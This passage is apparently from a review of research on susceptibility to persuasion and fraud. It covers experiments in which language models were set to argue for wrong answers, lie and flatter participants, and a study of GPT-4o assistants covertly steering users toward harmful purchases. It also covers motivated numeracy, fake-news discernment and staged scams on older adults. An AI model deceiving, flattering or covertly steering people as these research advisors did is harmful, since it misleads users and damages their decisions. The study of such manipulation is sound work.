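The exam experiments used a single message from a stranger, but *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied a persuader whose reliability people could learn about over time. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Many were counterintuitive, and a group of students who tried them beforehand got 47 percent right, slightly worse than guessing.

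Participants then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" for up to five minutes each. In most conditions the advisor was a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth). The researchers assigned it an answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant on two of these four, so agreement did not indicate whether it was right. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the table shows how often it persuaded them.

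| | Right on all four earlier questions | Right on two | Right on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: told the right answers, unsure of their own (123 students) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: not told, unsure (128 students) | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: told, confident and correct (106 students) | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: not told, confident and correct (97 students) | 38% | not tested | 48% |
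| Experiment 4: told, confident (140 adults) | 90% | 55% | not tested |

People became warier of a bad advisor when they learned the right answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, people trusted a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row about as much as one that had been right four times. The gap between 38 and 48 percent in Experiment 3 could easily be due to chance.

The 48 percent of participants who switched answers in Experiment 3 are stronger evidence of influence than the 89 percent in Experiment 2. For Experiment 2, the researchers chose the questions participants were least sure of, and in the matching first experiment they estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance. In Experiment 3, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer to participants who were on average 95 percent confident in the correct one, and fewer than 3 percent would have switched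 by chance.

Participants had some sense that the bad chatbot was unreliable, but noticing its errors evidently did not mean resisting it. In Experiment 2, participants rated the chatbot that had always been right as making fewer mistakes than the one that had always been wrong, yet followed both equally. In Experiment 1, where participants saw the errors confirmed, they rated the bad advisor's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and still took its side 61 percent of the time. They also could not tell whether it was mistaken or had instructions to mislead them.

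In Experiment 3, 42 percent of participants who had a conversation switched answers on the last question, compared with 17 percent of those who saw only a one-line message naming an answer as correct, with no reasons. In Experiment 4, other participants also played the advisor. Over all five questions, people ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83 percent of the time and with the human advisor 65 percent. The chatbot's messages were about four times as long, which would make them more persuasive to anyone who takes length as a sign of a strong argument, but they also used far more mathematics and general principles.

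Some false answers were hard for even a fluent chatbot to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54 percent of conversations. On 11 of the 30 questions, no chatbot ever gave up. A persuader can apparently argue strongly for some falsehoods but not others, and a target's reasoning is likely to help more when the false argument has flaws that are easy to find.

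### Who resisted the chatbot?

Participants in the first three experiments finished with a questionnaire on ten traits that might make people persuadable, including need for cognition. The researchers measured need for cognition with three statements, such as "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much". The chatbot's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of need for cognition. About two thirds of people typically score within one standard deviation of the average. The chatbot would persuade someone one standard deviation above the average roughly 8 points less often than someone one below it. By comparison, a bad track record that participants knew about lowered the chatbot's success rate by 46 points in Experiment 3.

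After Jones and colleagues corrected for having tested ten traits, the result for switching answers narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.054). They also measured how far participants' confidence moved towards the chatbot's answer. Each standard deviation of need for cognition predicted 3.6 points less movement, and this result remained significant after the correction (p = 0.009). No other trait had a significant result on either measure after the correction.

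This looks like general resistance, whereas the exam experiments point to selective persuasion, though the two may be compatible. Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether the chatbot was arguing for the truth, but they give a single figure for true and false answers together. If people high in need for cognition mainly resisted the false arguments, the combined figure would still show resistance. Separate figures would show whether they resisted mainly false arguments or true ones as well, which is more useful to know when the concern is manipulation.

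Another weakness is that participants filled in the questionnaire after the conversations. Someone who has just been talked out of several answers may be less inclined to agree that thinking is fun. Participants also had no financial reason to get the answers right. With money at stake, people who dislike hard thinking might have made more effort, which would narrow the gap.

Expertise did not detectably protect participants from persuasion. Participants rated how much they had studied physics, logic and probability, from none to advanced. Those who had studied more were slightly more accurate and confident at the start, but the chatbot persuaded them about as often as the others. In probability, the more expert participants were, if anything, easier to persuade (p = 0.036, uncorrected). Jones and colleagues suggest that a willingness to think carefully about the argument may help people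 resist persuasion more than expertise does.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Only 3 percent of the ratings were "advanced", and higher ratings went with so little extra accuracy on these questions that they were a poor guide to who knew the answers. Someone can have taken a physics course and still not recall why a particular claim about the Earth's smoothness is false. Wood and colleagues measured usable knowledge better by asking people to state what they knew. A fair test would have working physicists use the same chatbot.

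Confidence protected mostly people who were right. Across the experiments, the researchers' model predicted that a chatbot would win over 82 percent of people who held a correct answer with 50 percent confidence, and 60 percent of those who held one with 90 percent confidence. For people who began with a wrong answer, the same rise in confidence lowered the figure only from 83 to 77 percent. This suggests that confident people often had real reasons they could use in the conversation. But confidence was a poor guide to being right, since 45 percent of answers given with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

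The tactic most closely associated with success was flattery, which the researchers defined as complimenting the target's intelligence or reasoning. The odds of success were about two and a half times as high when a chatbot opened with flattery, even after adjusting for how the participant had begun the conversation. The researchers did not randomly assign the compliments, so the chatbot may have flattered people who already seemed persuadable. Still, a persuader may be able to exploit a person's pride in being clever.

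The participants in the first three experiments were psychology undergraduates at one American university, mostly women, with an average age of about 21. Students differ less in schooling, and probably in ability, than the public does, which makes any effect of either harder to detect. The fourth experiment recruited American adults online, with an average age of 37, but did not include the persuadability questionnaire. None of the four experiments gave participants an intelligence test.

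### Does education or training help?

Jones and colleagues' chatbot argued openly for an answer. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested assistants with a hidden aim, which is closer to manipulation in the strict sense. Their 233 participants took advice on imaginary purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or on emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, for instance a cheap tracker with a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. A neutral assistant was set up to help, a manipulative one was set up to steer the participant to a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal as the second plus a list of established manipulation tactics. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

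In the financial scenarios, participants moved towards a harmful option in 61 percent of cases with the manipulative assistant and 28 percent with the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. The list of tactics did not reliably change these rates. Most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. No more than 29 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, even in the financial scenarios, where suspicion was most common.

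Education did not predict who made worse choices. People who had stopped at high school did somewhat better than those with postgraduate degrees in the financial scenarios and somewhat worse in the emotional ones, but both differences could be due to chance. The researchers could have missed a substantial effect, because only 9 of the 116 people in the financial group and 17 of the 117 in the emotional group had stopped at high school.

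The analysis also estimates how education relates to people's choices across all three assistants, including the neutral one. It doesn't test whether the manipulative assistants did less damage among better-educated people. The result therefore counts against the idea that educated people make better choices after talking to an AI, but it is weaker evidence about whether education protects against manipulation than it first appears.

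Researchers can randomly assign a short lesson, unlike a university degree. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave some of 274 American participants a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which participants acted as a language model in training, predicting the next word, imitating sample answers and choosing the responses that earned the highest reward. The others watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then interacted with one of three AI agents, which asked for a charitable donation, tried to extract money for no stated cause, or recommended a hotel.

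The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 percent. If half the people who watched the video were persuaded, about 37 percent of those who took the tutorial would be. The evidence is modest, with a p-value of 0.045 and a plausible range of 4 to 65 percent for the reduction. Education again made no detectable difference, and each further level was associated with only 2 percent higher odds of being persuaded. No real money was involved, although the researchers asked participants to act as if it were.

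Participants who took the tutorial rated their own understanding of AI more highly, but this didn't explain why they were harder to persuade, because people who reported a better understanding were no more resistant than others. The tutorial may instead have made people warier in general, which would explain why persuasion fell for both the honest charity and the agent demanding money. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial promised more to the charity than the video group did (about $72 against $63) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 against $61), which hints at better judgement. However, Fan and colleagues don't report a test of whether these differences could be due to chance, and the averages leave out everyone who refused to pay.

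## Gun-control figures: reasoning skill used to defend a belief

The chatbot experiments covered topics such as sourdough, where nobody has a side to defend, but people do have sides on political facts. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, list American surveys in which Democrats and Republicans with more schooling, scientific knowledge or skill with numbers disagree more about climate change, fracking or vaccine safety. If ability mainly helped people see through bad claims, the most able people on both sides should be closest to the evidence, and so to each other.

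Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested two explanations for disagreements like these. One is that much of the public does not understand scientific evidence, in which case greater reasoning skill should narrow the political gap. The other is that people can understand the evidence but use that ability to protect beliefs that mark them as members of their group, in which case greater skill should widen the gap.

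### One set of numbers, two subjects

In 2013 the polling firm YouGov gave 1,111 American adults a problem the researchers had written. Some participants read about a trial of a new skin cream and saw the numbers below, except for the last column, which they had to work out themselves.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
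| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The cream appears to have made rashes worse, since 223 of 298 users (75%) got better, compared with 107 of 128 non-users (84%). At first glance it seems to work, because 223 is by far the largest number. Far more users got better than got worse, and more users than non-users got better. But those counts are misleading because the trial had more than twice as many users as non-users, and many rashes clear up without treatment. Another version swapped the column headings, which made the cream look harmful at first glance and helpful on a correct reading.

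Other participants saw the same numbers as the results of a study of cities, some of which had banned carrying concealed handguns. In the version where 223 of the cities with a ban had less crime, the quick reading is that bans reduce crime, which suits most liberals, but the correct reading is that bans increase it, which suits most conservatives. Swapping the headings reversed this too. Each participant saw one of the four versions.

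Participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. The average score was 3.7. Among the top tenth, who scored seven or more, 75 percent read the skin-cream numbers correctly, and party made no meaningful difference. Only 57 percent of the top tenth read the gun-control numbers correctly.

The next table shows how much numeracy helped with the gun-control numbers. Each figure is the researchers' model estimate of the advantage, in percentage points, of someone who scored seven over someone who scored three.

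| | Numbers supported their side | Numbers contradicted their side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (± 20) | 11 (± 20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (± 16) | 3 (± 16) |

Numeracy therefore widened the political gap. Among people who scored three, those who saw numbers that supported their side were 25 percentage points more likely to read them correctly than those who saw numbers that contradicted it. The difference was 45 points among people who scored seven. The increase of 20 points has a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could be as low as 4.

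Kahan and colleagues explain the result by arguing that people accept the quick reading of the data if it suits their politics and look for a flaw if it threatens them. Numerate people can then find the flaw. The researchers also think that able people use their skill to find support for their group's beliefs that less able members could not find or follow. Less numerate people did not simply choose their own side's answer, which gives this account some support. If they had, they would have done as well as numerate people whenever the correct reading suited their politics.

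According to Kahan and colleagues, this behaviour can be rational for the individual. One person's opinion about handguns has no effect on crime, but disagreeing with friends and coworkers about it can harm that person's relationships.

When the correct reading was unwelcome, numerate people did about as well as less numerate people, or slightly better. They were more divided because they were more often right when the correct reading suited them. The results therefore do not show that numerate people were easier to mislead.

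### Attempts to repeat the result

In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3,000 people. They had published their analysis plan beforehand, which stops researchers from picking the analysis that gives the result they want. They did not find that numeracy generally widened the political gap.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count ten independent teams that tried to reproduce the original result. One team, in Australia, succeeded, six failed, and three, including Persson's, got mixed results.

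The original authors replied that many of these studies had used small samples of easily recruited people, which may not have included enough typical Americans. They also questioned whether some of the studies were replications. A guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a blog connected with Kahan's research, makes the second point about an early failure to replicate the result by Ballarini and Sloman, who had mainly been testing a way to reduce bias.

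Stagnaro and colleagues met the objection about sampling by running their own study on a panel that represents the American population. One of the original authors agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. The 2,355 participants saw the original numbers attached to one of five subjects: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the numbers correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better by the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics.

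On gun control, the subject of the original experiment, the difference was in the opposite direction, but it could be due to chance. A welcome answer raised accuracy by 19 points among less numerate people and by 2 points among more numerate people. Only about 470 people saw each subject, so results for single subjects are much less certain than the combined result.

This is strong evidence against the claim that numeracy generally makes political bias worse. The bias itself replicated. Numerate people were more accurate than others, but in the combined results they favoured their own side just as much.

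Making the problem easier may help more. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, showed some participants the numbers as shaded lines of equal length to make the proportions visible at a glance. Accuracy was 56 percent with the lines and 43 percent with the table. The lines helped as much with the skin cream problem as with the gun control one, so they seem to have reduced confusion rather than political bias. But Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), in *Motivated Numeracy*, found that simplifying a problem of this kind reduced people's bias toward their own ideology.

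### Bias or prior beliefs?

Tappin and colleagues object to the study's design. Liberals and conservatives differ in what they have read and heard about guns as well as in their loyalties, so numbers that contradict a person's side usually also contradict what that person already believes about the facts. People also reason differently about surprising evidence on nonpolitical subjects. For example, a doctor may reasonably check an unexpected test result more carefully than an expected one.

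Kahan's own data contain a hint of this. Someone with average politics and average numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to read the numbers correctly when they showed that a ban increased crime than when they showed that it reduced crime. The researchers had not predicted this, and suggest that many people, whatever their politics, expected a ban to fail.

Participants only had to say which result the numbers supported, and no prior belief changes the arithmetic. A defender of the original interpretation could make this point, but a prior belief can still affect how much checking seems worthwhile. The experiment cannot distinguish someone who checks a result because it is surprising from someone who checks it because it is unwelcome.

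Tappin and colleagues therefore compared how people's beliefs changed with how an unbiased reasoner's would have changed. In their first study, 501 Americans rated how likely 16 political statements were to be true. After each rating they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew to be correct two times out of three. They later rated the statements again.

Suppose a Democrat thinks a statement is 80 percent likely to be true, a Republican thinks it is 20 percent likely, and both see FALSE. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, both should halve their odds. The Democrat's odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, or 67 percent, and the Republican's fall from 1:4 to 1:8, or 11 percent. They still disagree widely, but neither has shown bias. A Democrat who liked the statement and came down only to 75 percent would have shown bias.

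Across two studies, Tappin and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the unbiased answer. They found little evidence that these people deviated more in favour of their own party. However, a signal with a stated reliability leaves nothing to interpret, so a clever person has no weak step or loophole to exploit. The researchers acknowledge that their signals differ from the arguments in earlier experiments. Their result is good evidence about how people weigh clear information, but weaker evidence about how they respond to a long report or a skilled advocate.

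They also cite a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, which shows that measuring beliefs matters because people can criticize a message and still be influenced by it. Women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than other people of research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women, but they still raised their estimates of their own risk substantially.

Stagnaro and colleagues also measured prior beliefs. Accounting for them reduced the effect of a politically welcome answer only from 9 points to 8, so differences in prior belief do not seem to explain most of the bias. Neither politics nor prior beliefs had a stronger effect on more numerate people.

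In a sample of 1,000, Yu and Opfer found instead that numeracy widened the gap between people whose prior opinions the numbers supported and people whose opinions they contradicted. It did not reliably widen the gap between political camps. The pattern appeared even with the skin cream, which people turned out to have opinions about. The analysis was unplanned, and the data were odd. Overall accuracy was 50 percent, no better than guessing, and more numerate people did worse on two of the four versions. The finding needs to be replicated before readers can put much confidence in it.

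### True and false headlines

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who worked with Tappin on the belief study, had earlier asked whether analytic thinkers are better or worse at recognising false news. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The test measures whether people actually check an answer that comes easily, which a need-for-cognition questionnaire does not.

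In Pennycook and Rand's paper "Lazy, not biased", analytic thinkers were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the false ones suited their politics. This result favours the optimist described in Philosophy Talk's *Does Thinking Help Stop Fake News?*, who would expect analytic thinkers to believe fewer false stories that favour their own party. A pessimist would expect them to believe more, because they are better at rationalising such stories. Pennycook told PsyPost (2018) that it was hard to say how far the results would apply elsewhere, because the study had not taken place on a real social media platform.

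Later studies disagreed with each other. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, a review of the research, reports that Ross and colleagues confirmed the earlier result with 1,973 people, while Calvillo and Smelter found the opposite.

A reader can become more sceptical, and so reject more false headlines, without getting better at telling true from false. Suppose a reader sees 10 true headlines and 10 false ones, and accepts 8 of the true ones and 5 of the false ones. After a warning about fake news, the same reader accepts 5 of the true ones and 2 of the false ones. The reader now rejects three more false headlines but also three more true ones, so the number judged correctly is still 13 out of 20.

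Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, separated these abilities by pooling the raw data from 31 American studies, with 11,561 participants and 256,337 judgements of headlines. The table gives their main estimates for thinking, education and politics. A positive number means better discernment in the first column and a greater readiness to call any headline true in the second.

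| | Telling true from false | Readiness to call headlines true |
|---|---|---|
| Higher analytic thinking | 0.66 | −0.19 |
| More education | 0.07 (not clearly different from zero) | 0.10 |
| Headline suits the reader's politics | 0.10 (not clearly different from zero) | 0.29 |
| Extra effect of a politically welcome headline on analytic thinkers | 0.04 (not clearly different from zero) | 0.16 |

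Analytic thinkers were much better at telling true headlines from false ones, and somewhat more sceptical in general. People of all kinds were more likely to believe headlines that suited their politics, analytic thinkers more so. This gives some support to Kahan's side of the argument, but Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect is small and some large studies have not found it. More educated people were no better at telling true from false, and were slightly more inclined to believe what they read.

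When a false headline flatters an analytic thinker's party, the reader's discernment and scepticism make them less likely to believe it, but their stronger political preference makes them more likely to. About half of the 0.66 for discernment comes from rejecting false headlines and the rest from accepting true ones, so in a rough sum, discernment (0.33) and scepticism (0.19) outweigh political preference (0.16). The exact balance depends on how strongly the headline favours the party, but analytic thinkers should usually still be harder to fool, by a smaller margin than with a neutral headline.

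Familiar headlines also seem truer to people, who probably see more headlines that suit their own politics. Sultan and colleagues note that familiarity could therefore explain some or all of the apparent political preference.

Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, drew the same distinction in two new studies, one on political headlines and the other on statements about Covid-19 vaccines. In both, people who scored higher on cognitive reflection were better at telling true from false, but reflection had no robust relation to favouring one's own side. In the political study, which had 274 participants, reflection had a correlation of 0.30 with telling true from false and 0.11 with favouring one's own side. The 0.11 correlation was not statistically significant, but a sample of that size could easily miss an effect as small as the one Sultan and colleagues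 found.

In surveys, able people disagree more about politics than others do, and better discernment does not explain this. PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* describes one such survey, which followed 1,267 Americans from February to July 2020. The cause may be biased reasoning, or it may be that able people follow the news more closely and so learn more of what their own side says, which McGuire would call a difference in reception. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using a survey that does not assign people to messages.

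### Agreeing with a clever target

A manipulator could try to exploit this by giving clever targets claims that suit their politics, backed by flawed evidence that looks convincing at first glance. If Kahan and colleagues are right, the targets will have little reason to look further and won't use the skill that would normally expose the flaw. If Stagnaro and colleagues are right, skill will still help as much as usual, but the targets will lean towards the welcome answer as much as anyone else does. Either way, able people should find a bad argument more acceptable when it agrees with their politics. Neither experiment shows that this tactic works better on them than on other people.

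The closest test of flattery is another experiment by Kahan, from 2013, which Tappin and colleagues describe. Participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the researcher presented as a measure of open-minded thinking. Some then read that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others that sceptics do. People rated the test as more valid when told that their own side scored higher, and this tendency was strongest among the highest scorers. The objection about prior beliefs applies here too, since someone who already thinks that the other side ignores evidence has a reason to doubt a test that rates that side as more open-minded.

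Participants in these experiments also only judged a table, a headline or a test. Nobody used their answers to lead them to a new belief or action, which is what a manipulator usually wants. A supporter of gun control who accepts a flawed study in its favour has only kept an opinion. Persuading the same person to give money to a fake gun-control charity takes a further step. To test that step, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a persuader who agrees or disagrees with their politics, make the same unrelated request in both groups, and compare the results by participants' ability.

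Kahan and colleagues' own theory gives a reason to doubt that the effect would carry over. They argue that few factual questions become signs of group loyalty, and that on other questions able people use their skill to reach better conclusions. Their explanation also depends on mistakes doing little harm to the person who makes them, as with misreading gun statistics. Someone who misreads an investment offer can lose their savings, so they have a strong reason to get the answer right.

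## A staged scam call: thinking ability and fraud

Fraud is manipulation in the strict sense because the swindler lies. Researchers could in principle count how often it works, but they usually have to ask people whether they have been cheated, and many victims don't know, have forgotten or are too ashamed to say.

The staged scam on 644 older Americans avoided this problem. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*. They ran it in late 2021 on members of a long-running study of ageing at the Rush Alzheimer's Disease Center in Chicago. The targets were 86 years old on average, and more than three quarters were women. They took cognitive tests every year, so the researchers already had measures of their thinking ability. Nobody told the targets that the scam was an experiment.

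The researchers invented a government agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force. They sent each participant two letters, emailed the 223 people whose email addresses they had, and had a live agent call each person up to twice. The agent reported unusual activity on a file that affected the person's Social Security and Medicare benefits, and asked for personal information to check it.

Most people (441, or 68.5 percent) neither answered the phone nor called the agency. Another 97 (15.1 percent) spoke to the agent but questioned the story or refused to cooperate. The remaining 106 (16.4 percent) complied, going along without scepticism, and nearly three quarters of these gave away personal information. Just over half of the 203 people who spoke to the agent therefore complied. A real fraudster might have persuaded more people, since the agency did not exist and the agent applied little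 pressure. However, the researchers counted people as complying even if they only confirmed that they had not changed their account details.

### Who went along with the caller?

| Average for each group | No response | Sceptical | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive score (higher is better) | −0.05 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Financial literacy quiz | 74.7% | 80.0% | 72.8% |
| Scam awareness (higher is worse) | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
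| Years of education | 16.0 | 15.7 | 16.4 |
| Share with dementia | 14.3% | 4.1% | 14.2% |

The sceptics had the best cognitive scores, but they reliably outscored only the people who never responded. Their lead over those who complied was small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen sceptic would outscore a randomly chosen complier about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. On financial literacy, the sceptics reliably outscored the compliers by 7.2 percentage points (plausible range 1.2 to 13.3). Education made no detectable difference.

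When Yu and colleagues excluded the 82 people with dementia, the differences in cognition and financial literacy were no longer statistically significant, but low scam awareness was still associated with complying. For older people without dementia, the experiment is therefore stronger evidence that knowing about scams helps people resist them than that general thinking ability does.

Surprisingly, dementia was as common among people who complied as among people who never responded. Splitting the scam into two stages explains why.

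| | Spoke to the agent | Complied, of those who spoke | Complied, of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia (82 people) | 23% | 79% | 18% |
| No dementia (562 people) | 33% | 49% | 16% |

People with dementia were harder to reach but gave in more often once reached, and the two differences nearly cancelled out. Only 19 of them spoke to the agent, so the figure of 79 percent giving in is rough. Still, the pattern fits McGuire's model of reception and yielding. Yu and colleagues suggest that a person must function fairly well to respond to any approach, honest or not.

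People with some impairment who still manage their own affairs would then be at greatest risk. *Practical judgment in aging* proposes that risk peaks in this way, though its groups did not differ significantly in scam susceptibility. *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* found that among 50 older people with cognitive decline, those with better general cognition scored as more vulnerable on a questionnaire. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the samples behind it are small.

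### Declining cognition

The Rush researchers had linked cognition to scam susceptibility before they staged a scam. In *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons*, Boyle, Yu and colleagues (2012) asked 420 people without dementia how far they agreed with five statements, such as "If something sounds too good to be true, it probably is". Susceptibility on this questionnaire correlated at −0.30 with cognition and −0.13 with education, so cognition accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in people's answers.

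The participants had been taking cognitive tests for five and a half years on average, so Boyle and colleagues could also measure how fast their scores had declined. People whose scores had fallen one standard deviation faster were more susceptible to scams, by as much as if they were about five years older. This held among the 334 participants with no diagnosed impairment.

Education may matter mainly as a sign of thinking ability. In *Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults*, better-educated people were less susceptible to scams, but when the researchers adjusted for cognition, this association shrank by more than half and was no longer clearly different from zero. Scoring one unit higher on cognition (roughly a standard deviation on the tests) was associated with the same drop in susceptibility as being about 22 years younger.

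Poor judgement about scams can also appear before cognitive tests detect a problem. Rush University's *Scam Susceptibility May Be Early Sign of Dementia* describes a study that followed 935 older people without dementia for about six years. 2 Minute Medicine's *Poor scam awareness may be associated with increased risk of dementia* (2019) reports that each extra point on the study's scam questionnaire went with a 56 percent higher rate of Alzheimer's dementia (range 21 to 101 percent). Early brain disease probably damages people's judgement about strangers before it damages their memory.

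This evidence is about losing thinking ability in old age. It doesn't show that a healthy 40-year-old with an IQ of 120 is harder to cheat than one with an IQ of 100. The questionnaire is also an imperfect measure of whether people get cheated. One of its statements is about feeling obliged to answer the phone to unknown callers, which affects how often a swindler gets through as well as how the call goes.

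Evidence from actual victims supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* (Judges, Gallant and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 151 older people in Ontario and found that fraud victims reported lower cognitive ability than non-victims. But the participants rated their own abilities, and losing money to fraud could easily lower a person's opinion of their own ability.

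### Investment fraud and its well-informed victims

Surveys of investment fraud seem to show the opposite. AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes the usual victim in *Survey identifies common traits in victims of investment fraud* (2017) as an older, financially literate man with more education and a higher income than average.

Much of this profile goes back to the NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006). Its researchers interviewed 165 people who had verifiably lost at least $1,000 to investment or lottery fraud, and 150 randomly selected adults over 45 as a comparison. Investment victims answered 58 percent of the questions on a finance quiz correctly, against 41 percent for non-victims, though the researchers had expected them to know less. Of the investment victims, 69 percent had a college degree, against 37 percent of non-victims. Lottery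 victims scored only 32 percent on the quiz and had less education than non-victims, so the relationship between financial knowledge and victimization evidently depends on the type of fraud.

Having money to lose explains part of this. A person needs savings to invest in a fake oil well, and people who invest tend to know more about investing. Non-victims who were probably active investors scored 48 percent, so comparing the victims with them alone closes nearly half of the gap. The remaining gap was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). The victims also took the quiz after their losses, so some may have learned about finance from the experience.

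Another explanation is overconfidence. Kieffer and Mottola (2016), in *Understanding and Combating Investment Fraud*, cite research in which overconfident people were more likely to become fraud victims, and suggest that financial knowledge may make people feel invulnerable. They add that nobody had tested whether overconfidence explains the link between knowledge and fraud. The NASD researchers describe a trick that would exploit overconfidence, the "expert snare", in which the swindler praises the target's expertise so that the target is embarrassed to ask basic questions. Similarly, the chatbots did better after complimenting people's reasoning. Investment victims were more likely than others to say that they relied on their own experience and knowledge, though that could be true of a competent investor too.

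The researchers preferred a simpler explanation, that knowing how bonds work doesn't teach anyone to recognise a sales tactic. They counted an average of 8.6 tactics in each of 128 transcripts of fraudulent pitches that police had secretly recorded. The most common were the promise of riches and the claim that an offer was scarce.

### Being approached and giving in

None of these surveys measures resistance directly, because a person can avoid fraud by refusing an offer or by never getting one.

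chance of losing money = chance of being approached × chance of complying once approached

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. The last two columns add the people who lose money but won't admit it to an interviewer.

| | Approached | Comply once approached | Lose money | Admit it if they lost money | Victims the survey finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 60% | 10% | 6% | 50% | 3% |
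| Non-graduates | 20% | 20% | 4% | 25% | 1% |

Graduates are half as likely to fall for any given scam offer, but they receive three times as many, so they lose money more often. If they are also more willing to admit it, a survey will find three times as many victims among graduates as among non-graduates. A reader of that survey would conclude that education makes people gullible, even though in this case it halves their chance of falling for any given offer.

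Fraudsters choose their targets. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* describes an experiment with automated decoys in which scammers preferred to deal with a character who wrote like an older widow. In AARP's survey, 58 percent of investment-fraud victims got at least one investment sales call a month, compared with 32 percent of investors in general. Some of those calls may have resulted from the fraud, since a person who has paid once is an attractive prospect.

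Kieffer and Mottola tested the role of exposure with survey data on about 1,600 Americans aged 40 and over. Each person read descriptions of nine kinds of offer that are often fraudulent and said which they had received and whether they had lost money. College graduates had 42 percent higher odds of having lost money. They had also received 33 percent more kinds of offer, and once the analysis adjusted for offers received and for attitudes to risk and money, their odds were the same as everyone else's.

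Adjusting for offers weakened the link between financial knowledge and being a victim but did not remove it. Each extra correct answer on a five-question quiz was associated with 40 percent higher odds of being a victim before the adjustment and 19 percent higher odds after it. At the adjusted rate, someone with a 10 percent chance of being a victim would have a chance of just under 12 percent with one more correct answer.

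The adjustment is crude because Kieffer and Mottola counted kinds of offer, so fifty calls about oil wells counted the same as one. Everyone who had lost money had also, by definition, received at least one offer, which guarantees some link between offers and losses. Knowledgeable people may also remember offers better, or may look for investments without waiting for a call.

Reluctance to report fraud is a real problem in this research. The FINRA Foundation's *Financial Fraud and Fraud Susceptibility in the United States* (2013) found that 11 percent of respondents had lost money in a likely fraud, but only 4 percent said yes when asked directly whether they were victims. This reluctance probably doesn't explain the education gap in these data, because Kieffer and Mottola used the indirect question, which doesn't require anyone to call themselves a victim.

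A cleaner approach is to study only people whom a scammer has already contacted. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,408 people who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. The 47 percent who had not engaged with the scam averaged 3.3 on a five-question financial quiz, the 30 percent who had engaged without losing money averaged 3.0, and the 23 percent who had lost money averaged 2.7, so the more knowledgeable people did better. Education again made little or no difference, but having heard of the particular scam before made a large one. Of those who had heard of it, 9 percent lost money, compared with 34 percent of the rest.

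People who report scams are not typical, and less than 2 percent of these reports concerned investments, which could explain why the results differ. Financial knowledge gives people a reason to doubt a fake call from the tax office, but a fake investment appeals mostly to people who know enough about investing to be interested in it.

Studies that follow people over time would give stronger evidence, but those done so far are too small. Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, found that neither education nor income predicted which of 304 Americans would report fraud four years later, but only 19 people did. The estimate for each extra year of education ranged from 7 percent lower odds of reporting fraud to 43 percent higher odds.

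### Phishing emails and training

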